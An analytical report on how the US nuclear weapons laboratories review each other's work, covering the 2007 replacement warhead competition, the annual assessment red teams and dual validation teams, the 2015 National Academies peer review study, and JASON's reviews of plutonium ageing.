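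In an invented example, a Livermore physicist suspects that Los Alamos has used a poor estimate of how one material behaves. In a private review, the Los Alamos team could rerun its simulation with several other values. The result might hardly change, or the team might need to alter the design. In a large meeting, the team has to answer before it can rerun the simulation. A Navy officer who can't judge the physics may remember only that an expert had doubts.

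Having the customer present also changes the incentives. As with the W88, a rival could gain from a false alarm, and a designer who admitted a real fault might lose the work. This was especially awkward for a warhead that nobody could test, because officials had to choose largely by their confidence in each design, and a rival's doubts could reduce that confidence even if they later proved unfounded.

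The audience may still have improved the reviews. Reviewers who want to win have reason to read a 1,000-page proposal carefully, and officials heard objections that the laboratories might otherwise have settled between themselves. The committee credited the meeting with improving both designs, but it did not say what the improvements were or whether a private review would have led to them.

The evidence about resentment is also limited. The committee visited the laboratories years later and did not quote anyone who had been at the meeting. By then both laboratories had other reasons to be bitter, because Los Alamos had lost the competition and Congress had canceled the winning design. The committee thought the cancellation had made matters worse, but it blamed the meeting first. Livermore was resentful too, even though it had won.

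### Why Livermore won

On March 2, 2007, NNSA announced that the council had chosen Livermore's design. Thomas D'Agostino, the agency's acting head, said both designs met all the requirements. The main reason for the choice was greater confidence that Livermore's could be certified without a nuclear test, because it was more closely tied to earlier tests. In *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough*, Hafemeister called Livermore's design the more cautious one and the Los Alamos design the more creative one.

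Although Los Alamos lost the competition, the Los Angeles Times' *Livermore is picked to build new H-bomb* reported that it would support Livermore in preparing the final design. D'Agostino told the paper that research would continue on some features of the Los Alamos design and that Livermore's warhead might include them.

The choice makes sense for a country that had given up testing, but Los Alamos may not have known how heavily officials would weigh closeness to past tests. The Defense Department had ranked its main requirements for Cold War warheads. The new program had many more goals, and even after the council chose, a panel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) was still urging the department to say which characteristics mattered most. But Congress had told both teams to stay within tested limits, so the importance of past tests can't have been a complete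 surprise.

### What outside scientists questioned

By February 2006 both teams were fully confident that their designs would not need a nuclear test, but many outside scientists were not. The National Academies, in a 2002 study of the test ban that Hafemeister quotes, did not expect the stewardship program to make it possible to certify new nuclear designs without testing, unless the country accepted substantially less confidence in them. Sidney Drell, who had chaired the 1990 panel on warhead safety, told the Los Angeles Times that he didn't know what people were "smoking" if they expected to design new warheads without testing.

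The AAAS panel was more favorable. Bruce Tarter, a former Livermore director, chaired it, and several other members had also worked at the laboratories. In *The United States Nuclear Weapons Program* (2007), the panel concluded that the two designs could lead to a warhead that the laboratories could certify without a test, though it had not examined the designs in detail. It worried that both teams had been too ambitious about using the warhead to modernize the weapons factories, at the expense of a conservative design, and that they risked overselling the benefits.

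The panel knew that the laboratories were "red-teaming each other," but it wanted an independent group to carry out a broader and more intensive review. The group could be an existing one, such as JASON, or a mix of retired designers, younger weapons scientists and laboratory experts who had not worked on the design. Working alongside the retired designers would also help train the younger scientists.

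JASON completed its own review that autumn at the request of the House Appropriations Committee. JASON wrote in its unclassified summary that certification was "not yet assured" and that Livermore's certification plan needed more work. The scientists wanted a better physical understanding of the features meant to prevent accidental or unauthorized detonation. They also wanted to know how new manufacturing methods would affect the warhead's performance, and how its materials would age and interact over several decades.

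JASON was most concerned about how the warhead might fail. According to Lewis (2007), in *JASON Questions RRW*, it recommended further non-nuclear experiments so that computer models could predict failures as well as successes, and show where the models stopped being reliable. The design was close to tested ones but not identical to them. The Arms Control Association's *Panel Questions Warhead Concept Plausibility* reported JASON's warning that nobody could yet quantify how well the models predicted the effect of moving away from a tested design. This weakens the main argument for Livermore's design, because although staying close to past tests reduces the risk, the laboratories could not say by how much.

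The public record doesn't show that the rivals missed these problems. Los Alamos may have raised every one of them in the classified meeting, and JASON was examining a chosen design more than a year after the teams submitted theirs. Congress had also asked JASON a different question, whether anyone could certify such a warhead without a test, while the competitors had to persuade officials that one design was better than the other.

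Neither laboratory had much reason during the competition to ask whether anyone could certify a new warhead without testing. Los Alamos would have undermined its own entry by arguing that nobody could, because its design was further from the tested designs than Livermore's. Both laboratories also stood to lose the program if that argument succeeded, so they had a shared interest in accepting that certification was possible, even though their rivalry encouraged them to look for differences between the two designs.

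JASON wanted peer review to have a larger role than NNSA had planned. *Report reviews warhead design* (Snodgrass, 2007) quotes JASON's conclusion that establishing confidence in any replacement warhead "will require a new peer review process." JASON said the review team should include a broad range of people and have the authority to set formal computational or experimental tests for the designers. With that authority, reviewers would not have to accept the designers' choice of evidence. JASON also wanted an independent organization to check periodically whether the process was working.

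Both sides found support in JASON's summary. NNSA's *Independent Scientific Review Confirms Technical Approach to RRW* (2007) said that, with additional technical work, experiments and peer review, NNSA's approach could show that the warhead was certifiable. Lewis replied that the Hindenburg would also have been fine with enough enhancements. Peter Visclosky and David Hobson, the senior members of the House subcommittee that funded the program, said JASON's report raised serious questions that NNSA had to answer before going ahead.

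### Congress stops the work

Congress ended the program mainly because of policy objections, not technical doubts. In July 2007, before JASON finished its report, the House voted to give NNSA none of the $88.8 million it wanted for the next year. The House Appropriations Committee complained that the government was planning new warheads without first explaining what it needed nuclear weapons for, and while asking other countries to give up their nuclear ambitions. In December the final spending law removed NNSA's money for the warhead, and the agency told the laboratories to stop technical work and document what they had done.

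NNSA asked for $10 million in 2008, partly to refine the design and answer JASON's questions, but Congress again refused. The Obama administration formally ended the program in its 2010 budget request. NNSA had received about $70 million for it over three years.

Livermore never completed the engineering or built a prototype, so nobody found out whether its design was practical to manufacture or which of Los Alamos's criticisms were right. A prototype could not have shown that the warhead would produce the right yield, but it could have settled some of the disputes about materials and production. The designers also missed the chance to learn from a physical object whether their ideas work, which the National Academies committee considered an essential part of their training.

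According to the Congressional Research Service, the law that cut the warhead's funding also called for an Advanced Certification program to improve peer review, computer models and knowledge of how warheads fail. By 2009 the program's staff were using what the laboratories had learned from the canceled warhead.

### How the committee would have run the competition

The National Academies committee thought the competition had motivated designers and produced original ideas, but called it "not the right model" for the future. In January 2016 the committee's co-chairs, Paul Peercy and Jill Dahlburg, told a House subcommittee that the competition's execution had been "flawed" and had set back cooperation between the laboratories.

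The committee recommended that NNSA put the design requirements, objectives and selection criteria in writing before authorizing any work. The laboratories should then review each other's designs, and the designers should have a chance to answer the criticisms at a technical level, before anyone formally presented the results outside NNSA. The committee expected these changes to cost nothing.

Written criteria would make it harder for a losing team to suspect that officials had changed the rules, but only if the criteria showed which goals mattered most. If they listed every goal as equally important, designers would have to guess which to put first. The private review would give designers time to correct mistakes and let reviewers withdraw objections that turned out to be wrong.

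But a private review could let the laboratories keep serious problems to themselves. Mello had already accused them of protecting each other's programs, and during the x-ray laser dispute Livermore's director had discouraged a critic from writing to officials in Washington. NNSA could reduce this risk by requiring a written record of each major criticism and the designers' response, and giving that record to the Navy with the final designs. The Navy would then learn about any remaining disagreement with both sides' evidence available.

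The recommendation also protects the designers only from being heard too early by people outside NNSA. The agency could still attend the technical review, although it pays both laboratories and helps to choose the winner. Each team would therefore still have some reason to exaggerate its rival's faults and play down its own. That incentive matters less in the yearly assessments that began in 2008, which go only to the laboratory director who requested them and don't decide who gets funding.

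Senior staff at both laboratories told the committee that they still wanted competitions if NNSA managed them constructively and set clear guidelines. The committee proposed that future teams build prototypes that would never enter the stockpile, so that designers could practice without a production program at stake. *Physicists Present Divergent Views on Need for Nuclear Weapon Design Competitions* (Ambrose, 2016) describes objections that two physicists raised in written testimony for the 2016 hearing. Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, agreed that competitions could refresh designers' skills, but thought the proposal gave too little detail to judge its costs and benefits. Roy Schwitters, who had led JASON's steering committee at the time of its 2007 review, considered the proposal too vague to analyze seriously and warned of unintended consequences.

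## Since 2008, how each laboratory checks the other's warheads every year

In 2008, soon after Congress stopped work on the replacement warhead, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore and NNSA set up a less public kind of mutual review. Every year, a team from each laboratory assesses the other's warheads and reports privately to the director responsible for them. These reviews became part of the annual assessment, which was already more than ten years old.

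### From a presidential order to a law

When President Clinton announced in August 1995 that he would seek a treaty banning nuclear tests, he attached six conditions. Under one, the United States could leave the treaty and test again if the secretaries of defense and energy lost confidence in a warhead type they considered critical. The laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command would advise the secretaries. In the same statement, Clinton ordered a yearly report on the stockpile. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles 2020), a Los Alamos paper, treats that order as the start of the present system. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the reports continued.

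Clinton called the yearly exercise "certification," but the laboratories now avoid that word. Officials told GAO for a February 2007 report that a laboratory certifies a warhead once, and that the certification lasts until the government withdraws it or retires the warhead. The annual assessment covers whether each type still meets the standards it met when it was certified, and whether a nuclear test is needed to settle a doubt about it.

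Congress put the process into law in December 2002, in the defense act for fiscal year 2003, and added the red teams. GAO studied the 2005 and 2006 assessments and found that red team members could interview employees without telling the laboratory's managers in advance. Some members were retired, which officials thought made them more independent. But the teams had no budgets of their own and could not run experiments or gather data, though they could recommend that the laboratory repeat a measurement they doubted.

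The reviews that began in 2008 filled much of this gap. Under the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process, reviewers build their own computer model of the other laboratory's warhead and run it with their own tools. This resembles dual revalidation, the full double assessment of the W76 in the 1990s, but the reviewers concentrate on issues the requesting director has chosen. The directors had taken a small step toward this in 2006, when they began to sit together for technical briefings from both staffs.

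Congress later authorized and paid for the reviews. It authorized them in October 2009, in the defense act for fiscal year 2010, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code (2021). The reviewers were named "dual validation teams" in that act.

### What the law requires now

The rules are now in section 6117 of title 10 of the U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*. Congress moved them there in December 2025 from title 50, and the provisions on reviewers have the same wording as in the U.S. Code's old version. They describe two kinds of team:

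| | Red team | Independent assessment team ("dual validation team") |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Each laboratory director must use at least one | NNSA may establish them |
| Members | Must include experts from both of the other laboratories | Weapons experts from the design laboratory that is not responsible for the warhead |
| Task | Challenge the director's assessments and any independent evaluation | Evaluate the warhead's condition with independent calculations and experiments |
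| Recipient of the findings | The laboratory director | The laboratory responsible for the warhead |

NNSA could therefore abolish the independent assessment teams without breaking the law. The red teams would remain, but the annual assessment would lose the only reviewers required by law to make their own calculations. When Congress wrote "may" in 2009, the word made little practical difference because the directors already wanted these reviews. It could matter more under a director who disliked the other laboratory's questions or an administrator who wanted to save money.

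If NNSA establishes the teams, the law entitles them to all inspection and underground test data for every weapon in the stockpile, so Livermore's experts can compare a Los Alamos warhead with others that behaved differently. Another section of the U.S. Code requires the government's stockpile plan to cover how each laboratory will get "full and complete access to all weapons data" for peer review. This access matters because reviewers who see only what the designers choose to show them may not realize that anything is missing.

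The red team, which includes experts from Sandia and both design laboratories, also has to challenge the independent evaluation. If Livermore raises a doubt about a Los Alamos warhead, the red team is supposed to check whether the doubt is justified, as well as examine the warhead itself. That offers some protection against false alarms.

### One year at Los Alamos

Shalles describes how the process worked at Los Alamos in 2020. In January, NNSA sent the director a detailed schedule and a letter setting out what the reports had to cover. GAO found that the letters sent in the mid-2000s also told the laboratories not to use the reports to promote particular upgrades or new facilities. This instruction suggests that someone in Washington partly shared Mello's worry that the laboratories might use technical reports to lobby for money.

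Los Alamos and Sandia then write a joint report on each weapon they are responsible for: the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *foundation of stockpile confidence*, assessment coordinator Kevin Smale calls the laboratory's classified archive "the starting point every year". It holds tens of millions of records, many of which exist nowhere else. The reports summarize recent inspections, flight tests, computer models and experiments, and describe any faults still under investigation. The laboratories do no new calculations or experiments for the reports.

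Each report goes through three drafts. Los Alamos group leaders and program managers read the first in mid-March. The second goes out in late April to NNSA, Livermore, Sandia and a joint group of military and NNSA officials for each weapon. Los Alamos's deputy directors read the third in early July, and the final version follows at the end of the month.

A Livermore scientist who reads the April draft can ask why it omits something or why its conclusions seem stronger than the evidence. But the draft is only a summary, so the scientist can't tell from it whether an underlying calculation is right. Shalles writes that the reporting process does not, strictly speaking, involve inter-laboratory peer review, although the reports summarize any such reviews from the previous year.

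The substantive checking happens while the drafts are being written. The director appoints the red team in February, and its members read the drafts, interview staff and attend the director's briefings. Livermore has a separate team for each of the four Los Alamos weapons. These teams focus on nuclear performance but can also examine materials, chemistry and engineering. Each gives preliminary findings to the Los Alamos technical staff in April and to the deputy director for weapons in July, then briefs the director in August. The red team presents its conclusions to the director and delivers its written report the same month.

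Suppose a Livermore team calculates a much smaller margin for one weapon than Los Alamos does. The Los Alamos designers hear about it in April and have four months to find the cause. They may find that Livermore used an outdated measurement, which resolves the disagreement, or they may find a mistake of their own and correct it in the July draft. If the two sides still disagree in August, the director hears both and has about a month to decide what to write. This schedule gives designers time to answer criticism, which they lacked when the laboratories criticized each other's replacement warheads in front of the Navy. It also makes the value of the reviews hard to measure, because an error the laboratories fix in April may never appear in the director's letter.

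The director signs the letter by September 30. The director must state in it whether a nuclear test is necessary and whether any test would be useful even if unnecessary. The director must also judge whether the laboratory's scientific tools and the weapons factories' methods are adequate. The law requires summaries of what the red team and the Livermore teams concluded, and of any investigations into possible defects.

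The head of Strategic Command writes a separate letter, due by December 1, with advice from a group of retired weapons experts who meet for a week each June to discuss the stockpile. The secretaries of defense and energy send all the letters to the president by February 1, and the president forwards them to Congress by March 15. GAO counted seven kinds of report in the process, which lasts about 14 months. Officials told GAO that if a weapon needed a nuclear test, they would tell the president and Congress immediately rather than wait for the process to finish.

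### Written findings that arrive after the letter

The Livermore teams deliver their written reports in December, more than two months after the Los Alamos director signs the letter, so the director has to summarize their results in September from briefings and preliminary reports. The red team has the same difficulty, because it is supposed to challenge Livermore's evaluation as well as the Los Alamos assessment, but it finishes in August.

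This is probably harmless in most years. The director has heard the teams in person, and their December reports can inform the next assessment. But a team that has to write down its argument may find a gap in it, or realize that a doubt is more serious than it sounded in the briefing. A written objection is also harder to soften in a summary.

The law gives the directors until December 1 to submit their letters, so Los Alamos doesn't have to finish in September. But signing later would leave Washington less time to prepare its own report, and giving Livermore an earlier deadline would leave the teams less time for calculations. Having each team write a short statement of its main findings before the director signs would solve most of the problem without moving either date.

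### Why the findings go to the director who asked for them

The requesting director has a lot of control over the process. According to the National Academies committee, the director chooses the issues, and the other laboratory's team reports directly to the director. The director's own designers then respond, and the director considers both sides before writing the letter. The results are not used to decide who gets money or work.

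The directors defended this arrangement because it leaves the laboratories with little reason to attack each other or become defensive. Some current and former directors told the committee that the process worked because it had "no winner and no loser," only a better understanding of the stockpile. A designer who admits a fault doesn't lose the warhead to the other laboratory. The committee agreed that people were much more likely to discuss technical problems constructively when the stakes were low.

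The committee also saw practical advantages. If inspectors find a serious problem in a warhead, both laboratories already have a working model of it and can start on the problem at once. The two teams share all their methods and results, so the reviewers learn things they can use on their own warheads. The committee thought this gave working scientists a strong incentive to take part. That partly replaces the incentive reviewers lost when design competition ended.

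But curiosity and professional pride are weaker incentives than a new warhead program, and because each laboratory reviews the other, both have some reason to go easy. The director has to sign the letter, though, and will be embarrassed, or worse, if a problem that Livermore could have found turns up the following year. The director should therefore want to hear bad news early, at least from reviewers who won't pass it on to the Navy.

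Much of the evidence that the arrangement works comes from the people who run it. The National Academies committee relied partly on current and former directors, some of whose colleagues had created the process. But the committee's own members, some of whom had long experience of nuclear weapons work, called the process "very beneficial" and credited it with increasing confidence in the stockpile. Greater confidence is good only if it is justified, and an easy review can raise confidence as much as a demanding one.

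### The objection to private review

The reviewers report their findings to the director of the laboratory whose work is under review. That director could choose easy questions, accept the designers' answer too readily and mention any remaining disagreement in one mild sentence. Reviewers from the other laboratory would have no formal way to object. Congress did not give even the red teams the right to appeal to cabinet secretaries, which the Drell panel had proposed.

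In 2007, GAO reported that Los Alamos shared red team findings with its director and senior weapons managers, while Livermore and Sandia shared them more widely with their staff. Limiting the audience may make it easier for a red team to be blunt, but the scientists who could learn most from a criticism may never see it.

Congress has put some limits on the director's discretion. The director must include summaries of the reviewers' findings and must also discuss the red team's findings. The secretaries can add comments but must pass on the letter unchanged. Wallace (2018), in *Developing the Annual Assessment*, wrote as director of Los Alamos that nobody can alter the specifics once the laboratory issues the letter. Since 2013, the law has also required the directors and the head of Strategic Command to brief the defense committees by the end of March if the president doesn't get the letters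 to Congress by March 15.

These rules protect the director very well from political interference, but they give the reviewers less protection from the director, because Congress is entitled only to the director's "concise summary", not the full reports behind it. A member of Congress who wanted to read the Livermore team's own words would have to know enough to ask for them.

Strategic Command's advisers write their own report on every warhead, which gives the military some outside criticism that does not pass through a laboratory director. GAO found that the advisers drew attention to points on which they disagreed with the laboratories or NNSA. But the advisers meet in June, two months before the Livermore teams brief the Los Alamos director, and they do not repeat the laboratories' calculations.

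The public learns almost nothing about these reviews because the law requires the letters to go to the president and Congress "in classified form only." That is reasonable for documents about the weaknesses of nuclear weapons, but it leaves the public with only the directors' statements of confidence. Wallace wrote that the red team and the Livermore teams had briefed him that summer, then praised the laboratory's staff and said he had signed with confidence. In Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director ‘absolutely confident in the stockpile’* (2025), Sandia's director, Laura McGill, said that three independent teams had raised questions "to make sure we have not missed something." Neither director described any of the reviewers' questions. Their statements would probably sound much the same whether the review was superficial or was thorough and found nothing.

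GAO's 2007 report doesn't settle the matter. It describes the process, as members of Congress had requested, and predates the independent assessment teams. An auditor with the right clearances could learn much more by comparing several years of the Livermore teams' written reports with the directors' summaries of them. The auditor could then publish how often the teams disagreed with the designers, and how often the director's letter mentioned the disagreement, without revealing anything about a weapon.

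### Changes in 2025 and 2026

McGill signed her first letter on September 22, 2025. It drew on a year of work that included taking at least one weapon of each type to the Pantex plant in Texas for examination and testing. Sandia had also begun giving its reviewers new evidence to debate by testing hardware under acceleration, spin, vibration and shock at the same time, because hardware reacts differently to the combination than to each one separately.

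Three months later, U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) moved the rules on annual assessment to title 10. The act kept existing orders and decisions in force, so NNSA did not have to set up the teams again. It also created a program to develop new or modified nuclear weapons quickly, with the goal of producing the first one within five years of starting a project. To save time, NNSA is to reuse existing components and adapt its rules for accepting risk to suit each project.

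The annual assessment covers only weapons in the stockpile, so a weapon from the new program would not come under it until entering service. During development, its designers would depend on separate reviews. The quality of those reviews is especially important because there would be no nuclear test to reveal a defect like the W52's.

The ageing of plutonium is a more immediate problem. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), a review by the group of independent scientists that had examined the replacement warhead, found the laboratories on track to update their estimates of margin and uncertainty by fiscal year 2030. These estimates will show how each weapon's margin changes with the age of its pit, the plutonium part at its core. But JASON warned that some of the statistical work was "multivariate, difficult, and risky," especially with old data collected for other purposes. For example, two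 old tests might have used pits that differed in design and temperature as well as age, and an analyst would have to separate the effect of age from the effects of the other differences.

JASON therefore wanted the laboratories to document these analyses thoroughly and submit them to "rigorous external peer review." The other design laboratory could provide some of that review, and a second team might well separate the effects differently. But both teams would work from the same limited set of tests, so outside statisticians could be useful even if they had never designed a weapon.

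GAO's audits in 2026 examined the resources behind the assessments but not the reviews themselves. In one, GAO reported that NNSA had not updated its overall assessment of which scientific facilities would need investment, although its priorities had changed. Many of these facilities are decades old, and the laboratories need them for the experiments that now replace nuclear tests. The other, *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October, covered staff cuts at the agency during its largest workload since the Cold War. Federal staff set the schedule for the annual assessment and comment on the drafts, so the cuts could leave the laboratories with less outside scrutiny.

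## What the 2015 National Academies inquiry found about inside and outside reviewers

When Congress ordered the National Academies study, it asked about "known instances" in which peer review at the weapons laboratories had succeeded or failed in finding problems. The committee's answer is the best public evidence on whether rivals review more sharply than colleagues do, but it describes only a few cases, most of them in a few sentences. In two cases, an individual reviewer noticed something the laboratories had overlooked. Both reviewers were outsiders but not rivals.

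### How the committee gathered its evidence

The committee began work in June 2014 and spent one day hearing evidence at each laboratory. It sent its questions in advance and let each laboratory choose the speakers and topics. Senior managers from all three laboratories attended every visit. At Sandia, staff presented 11 case studies, each scheduled for about 20 minutes.

The committee heard much less from anyone else. Two members met two Navy officials for an hour in January 2015, and three members met British officials the evening before. One of the Navy officials was Barry Hannah, who had chaired the group overseeing the competition for the replacement warhead. The agendas in the National Academies report list no outside critic of the laboratories.

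Thirteen people finished the study, and at least six had worked for one of the three laboratories. Robert Selden had worked at both Los Alamos and Livermore, and since 2003 had chaired the Strategic Command team whose yearly review the National Academies report praises. Michael Anastasio had taken part in ten nuclear tests and had directed Livermore and then Los Alamos. He was running Los Alamos in 2008, when the directors set up the yearly independent assessments that the committee judged "very beneficial." He also sat on the boards of the companies that managed the two laboratories, according to the report's biographies.

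These members could follow a classified technical argument and probably knew what a weak review looked like. But they were judging practices that some of them had helped create. The committee's warning about insiders who are too close to a program applies to the committee itself. The Department of Energy also paid for the study, though the co-chairs told Congress in their National Academies testimony that NNSA "went out of its way" to give them full information.

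### Who found each problem

Each laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews a year, and about half of them are in-house. The committee's main cases from the years since testing ended are these:

| Case | Who found the problem or the solution | Relationship to the people under review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in a Sandia safety system | Reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment | Outsider, not a competitor | The Air Force made changes |
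| Disagreement about plutonium's properties | Los Alamos and Livermore together | Rivals | Less uncertainty in simulations |
| How to study plutonium ageing | Specialist in nuclear fuel | Outsider with no weapons experience | Both design laboratories adopted the method |
| Cost of refurbishing the B61 bomb | Sandia review teams | Colleagues | A saving of more than $1 billion |
| Deteriorating parts | In-house reviewers | Colleagues | Repairs, some of them incomplete |

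The Sandia safety system is the only case in which the committee says one group of reviewers missed an error that another found. Sandia's staff had made a mathematical mistake involving a safety signal in a warhead's arming, fuzing and firing system. In-house reviews missed it, but a British reviewer who had never worked on weapons systems caught it, according to the National Academies report.

The committee called this person a peer, although by its own definition a peer must be able to do the work under review. Someone who had never worked on weapons systems probably could not have designed the whole system, but could check the mathematics. Lack of experience may have helped, because a Sandia engineer might have assumed that earlier reviewers had already settled the calculation. Competition is a less likely explanation, since the British establishment does not compete with Sandia for American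 work.

The long disagreement between Los Alamos and Livermore about plutonium is the best argument for having two rival laboratories. Designers need an equation of state for plutonium, which relates its density, pressure and temperature, and the two laboratories had derived theirs in fundamentally different ways. They finally examined in detail where each approach did and did not fit the data. This settled some of the differences and reduced the uncertainty in both laboratories' simulations.

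A single laboratory might never have known there was a problem, because it would have had one equation of state that fitted the data reasonably well, and its in-house reviewers would have used the same one. But the two laboratories disagreed for years before they resolved the matter, so the second opinion was useful only once people worked out why it differed. The committee does not say which laboratory was wrong, or whether the work changed anyone's judgment of a warhead. The laboratories were still using different equations of state in 2015, so they had resolved some of their differences without adopting a single model.

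They had also disagreed about how much to worry about the ageing of plutonium, and were designing experiments to find out. A person who knew about nuclear fuel suggested an approach that both then adopted. This expertise was relevant because reactor engineers have long studied how radiation damages materials. The person was neither a rival nor a peer by the committee's definition. The committee does not name the person or describe the approach.

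In-house reviewers had successes too. Sandia wanted a cheaper way to refurbish the B61 bomb, so it formed review teams to look at reusing some components, and they found the option that saved more than $1 billion. People who knew the old parts well were probably right for this job, but their task was to find savings, so the case is weak evidence of how well colleagues find each other's mistakes. Better evidence is that all three laboratories told the committee about in-house reviews that had caught significant design or production problems.

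### Rivals and independent outsiders

A rival such as Livermore can repeat a Los Alamos analysis with its own methods and may gain if Los Alamos is wrong. An independent outsider has no stake in their competition and may know a technique that neither laboratory uses, but usually can't repeat the whole analysis. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment has features of both, because it has its own weapon designers but can't compete with the American laboratories for warhead work.

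The committee's term "external peer review" covers review by anyone doing equivalent work at another institution, whether or not that institution competes with the one under review. The committee also praises "outside perspectives" more broadly, including those of people from industry and universities. This is evidence for bringing in people with different training, but much weaker evidence that they need to be competitors.

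The rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore had also changed by 2015, after more than 20 years without a full design competition. The committee's clearest example of one laboratory defeating the other's idea was the x-ray laser, which dated from the years of nuclear testing. The more recent work on plutonium was closer to a collaboration between two groups that had started with different answers.

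### Plutonium ageing from 2006 to 2026

The committee counted plutonium ageing as a success for outside review, but the full history is more complicated. In 2006 NNSA wanted Los Alamos and Livermore to estimate how long the pits in existing weapons would last. The laboratories prepared a joint assessment, which NNSA asked the JASON scientists to review.

Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007), in *Pit Lifetime*, defined the end of a pit's life as the time T when the shrinking margin equals the uncertainty:

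M(T) = U(T)

In the simplest case, the uncertainty stays at its starting value, U₀, while the margin starts at M₀ and falls by a fixed amount S each year. The lifetime is then:

T = (M₀ − U₀) / S

Suppose a weapon starts with a margin of 30 and an uncertainty of 10, and loses 0.2 of margin a year. Its pit lasts 100 years, until the margin has fallen to the uncertainty. If a second laboratory puts the uncertainty at 12, the lifetime falls only to 90 years. But if the starting margin is 12, the first laboratory gets a lifetime of 10 years and the second gets zero. Hemley and colleagues warned more generally that for weapons with little margin, different ways of handling errors would give different lifetimes. A second laboratory's calculation is most useful for these weapons, though the two laboratories are also most likely to disagree about them.

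JASON found that most pit types would last at least 100 years, and that the laboratories had ways to deal with the others. Its highest-priority recommendation was more peer review of the estimates within weeks, and the laboratories had largely finished this by the time the report appeared. NNSA announced that JASON had peer reviewed the process behind the estimates, though JASON's members are advisers rather than peers. The pool of experts was small, and two of the report's 13 authors, John Cornwall and David Hammer, later served on the National Academies committee.

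Siegfried Hecker, a plutonium expert who directed Los Alamos until 1997, gave a less flattering account. According to Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* (2018), he said that scientists at the two laboratories disagreed but were pressured to reach a consensus that JASON could review, and that they left important questions open. If he is right, preparing for the outside review suppressed the disagreement that makes a second laboratory useful, and JASON would have learned more from two separate estimates.

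JASON may still have known about the disagreement, because both laboratories had briefed it since 2004. The National Academies committee wrote in 2015 that the laboratories had held different views on ageing "until fairly recently." This fits Hecker's account, though the committee gave no dates.

A 2012 Livermore study found no unexpected ageing problems in plutonium for at least 150 years. A Los Alamos spokesman told the Arms Control Association that the study supported plans for limited pit manufacturing at Los Alamos. In 2018 Terry Wallace, then the Los Alamos director, told Physics Today that "we disagree significantly" with JASON's 2006 findings, partly because ageing also affects how plutonium interacts with other parts of the weapon. Los Alamos is the only American site that can make pits for weapons, so it stands to gain work if old pits need replacing. That is a reason to check its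 argument carefully, but Wallace's technical point could still be correct.

In a 2019 letter, JASON reported no impending problem but said the laboratories had not given ageing studies enough priority over the previous decade. Hecker had blamed JASON's earlier, reassuring report for a "dramatic decline" in that research. JASON also warned that the computer codes might be unreliable for aged pits, and urged the government to resume pit manufacturing as quickly as possible. This time the laboratories did not have to agree on a joint position, and when NNSA (2020) sent the letter to Congress, it enclosed responses from both Los Alamos and Livermore.

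JASON completed its latest study in March 2026, five years into a ten-year research plan. Before 2010, tests on plutonium as old as that in the stockpile had shown no loss of the properties that matter to a weapon, partly because the metal repairs some of its own radiation damage. Later experiments detected some effects of age. JASON concluded that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes did not cast doubt on how the weapons would perform now.

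This is consistent with the reassuring findings of 2006, but the public summary gives no new estimate of how long pits will last. JASON also still wanted the country to be able to make new pits in case ageing caused problems later. The introduction to *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) therefore goes too far in describing pit ageing as a problem that scientists say does not exist. JASON's findings do weaken the argument that replacing pits is urgent.

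*Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026) reports that NNSA released the summary in August 2026 but withheld the full report. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) reports that the agency had first tried to withhold the unclassified summary too.

### Few reviews changed a program's course

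The committee gave two explanations for why so few reviews had led to a major change of course. The laboratories' research teams are good and usually get things right, and a list of successes leaves out the mistakes that designers find while preparing for a review.

The committee thought that preparing for a review "may be the most important benefit" of having one. A designer may notice that one frame of a simulation doesn't look right, trace it to a mistake and correct it before the reviewers arrive. Most mistakes are subtle, so the committee thought expert designers were more likely to find them than expert reviewers were.

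This explanation is plausible, but the committee offered no figures for it. It also makes the value of rivalry harder to judge. A Los Alamos designer might prepare more carefully for Livermore than for a Los Alamos colleague, in which case Livermore could improve the work without finding any errors. Or the designer might prepare just as carefully for any respected reviewer. To find out, the laboratories would need to record the mistakes that designers fix after learning who will review their work.

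The committee also looked for cases in which peer review had failed to find a problem and "did not find any clear examples of this." Yet it reported that Sandia's in-house reviews, which it classed as a type of peer review, missed the mathematical error. The committee may have counted the case as a success because a reviewer eventually found the mistake. But that way of counting leaves very few possible failures, because any error a later reviewer finds counts as a success and any error nobody finds remains unknown.

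Some reviews found problems that were not then fixed. In-house reviewers raised a concern about the igniter for a rocket motor in the B61, but their results were not solid enough to persuade the production team to pay for a better solution. Someone told the committee that a more rigorous review would probably have persuaded the team. In other cases the Air Force or Navy did not follow the reviewers' recommendations, perhaps because of cost or other priorities. The committee thought these reviews were still useful, because they gave officials a choice and increased confidence that someone had looked carefully. That judgment is fair if the officials understood the risk they were accepting. Officials would not necessarily have found a rival's review more persuasive, since they might have suspected the rival's motives.

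The National Academies committee added that nuclear tests would have found "few, if any," of the problems in its cases. This is easy to believe for a mathematical error in a safety system or an expensive refurbishment plan. It is less certain for ageing in general, because Cold War tests showed that both laboratories had misjudged how ageing affected some warheads.

### Why the cases can't measure the effect of rivalry

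The committee did not compare in-house reviewers, rivals and independent outsiders on the same piece of work, or count how many serious faults each kind of review found. The laboratories together take part in more than 2,000 reviews a year, though this figure counts some reviews more than once.

The order of the reviews can also make outsiders look better than they are. Suppose 1,000 errors go through three in-house reviews, and each review independently misses 20 percent of the errors it sees. The number left at the end is:

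1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8

An outside reviewer who is just as good as the colleagues would find six or seven of these eight errors. Each would make a striking story of an outsider catching what three in-house reviews had missed, even though the colleagues had found the other 992 and the outsider had no special advantage. If colleagues tend to miss the same errors, many more than eight would get through, and there would be good reason to bring in someone different. The single British case can't show which of these situations Sandia was in.

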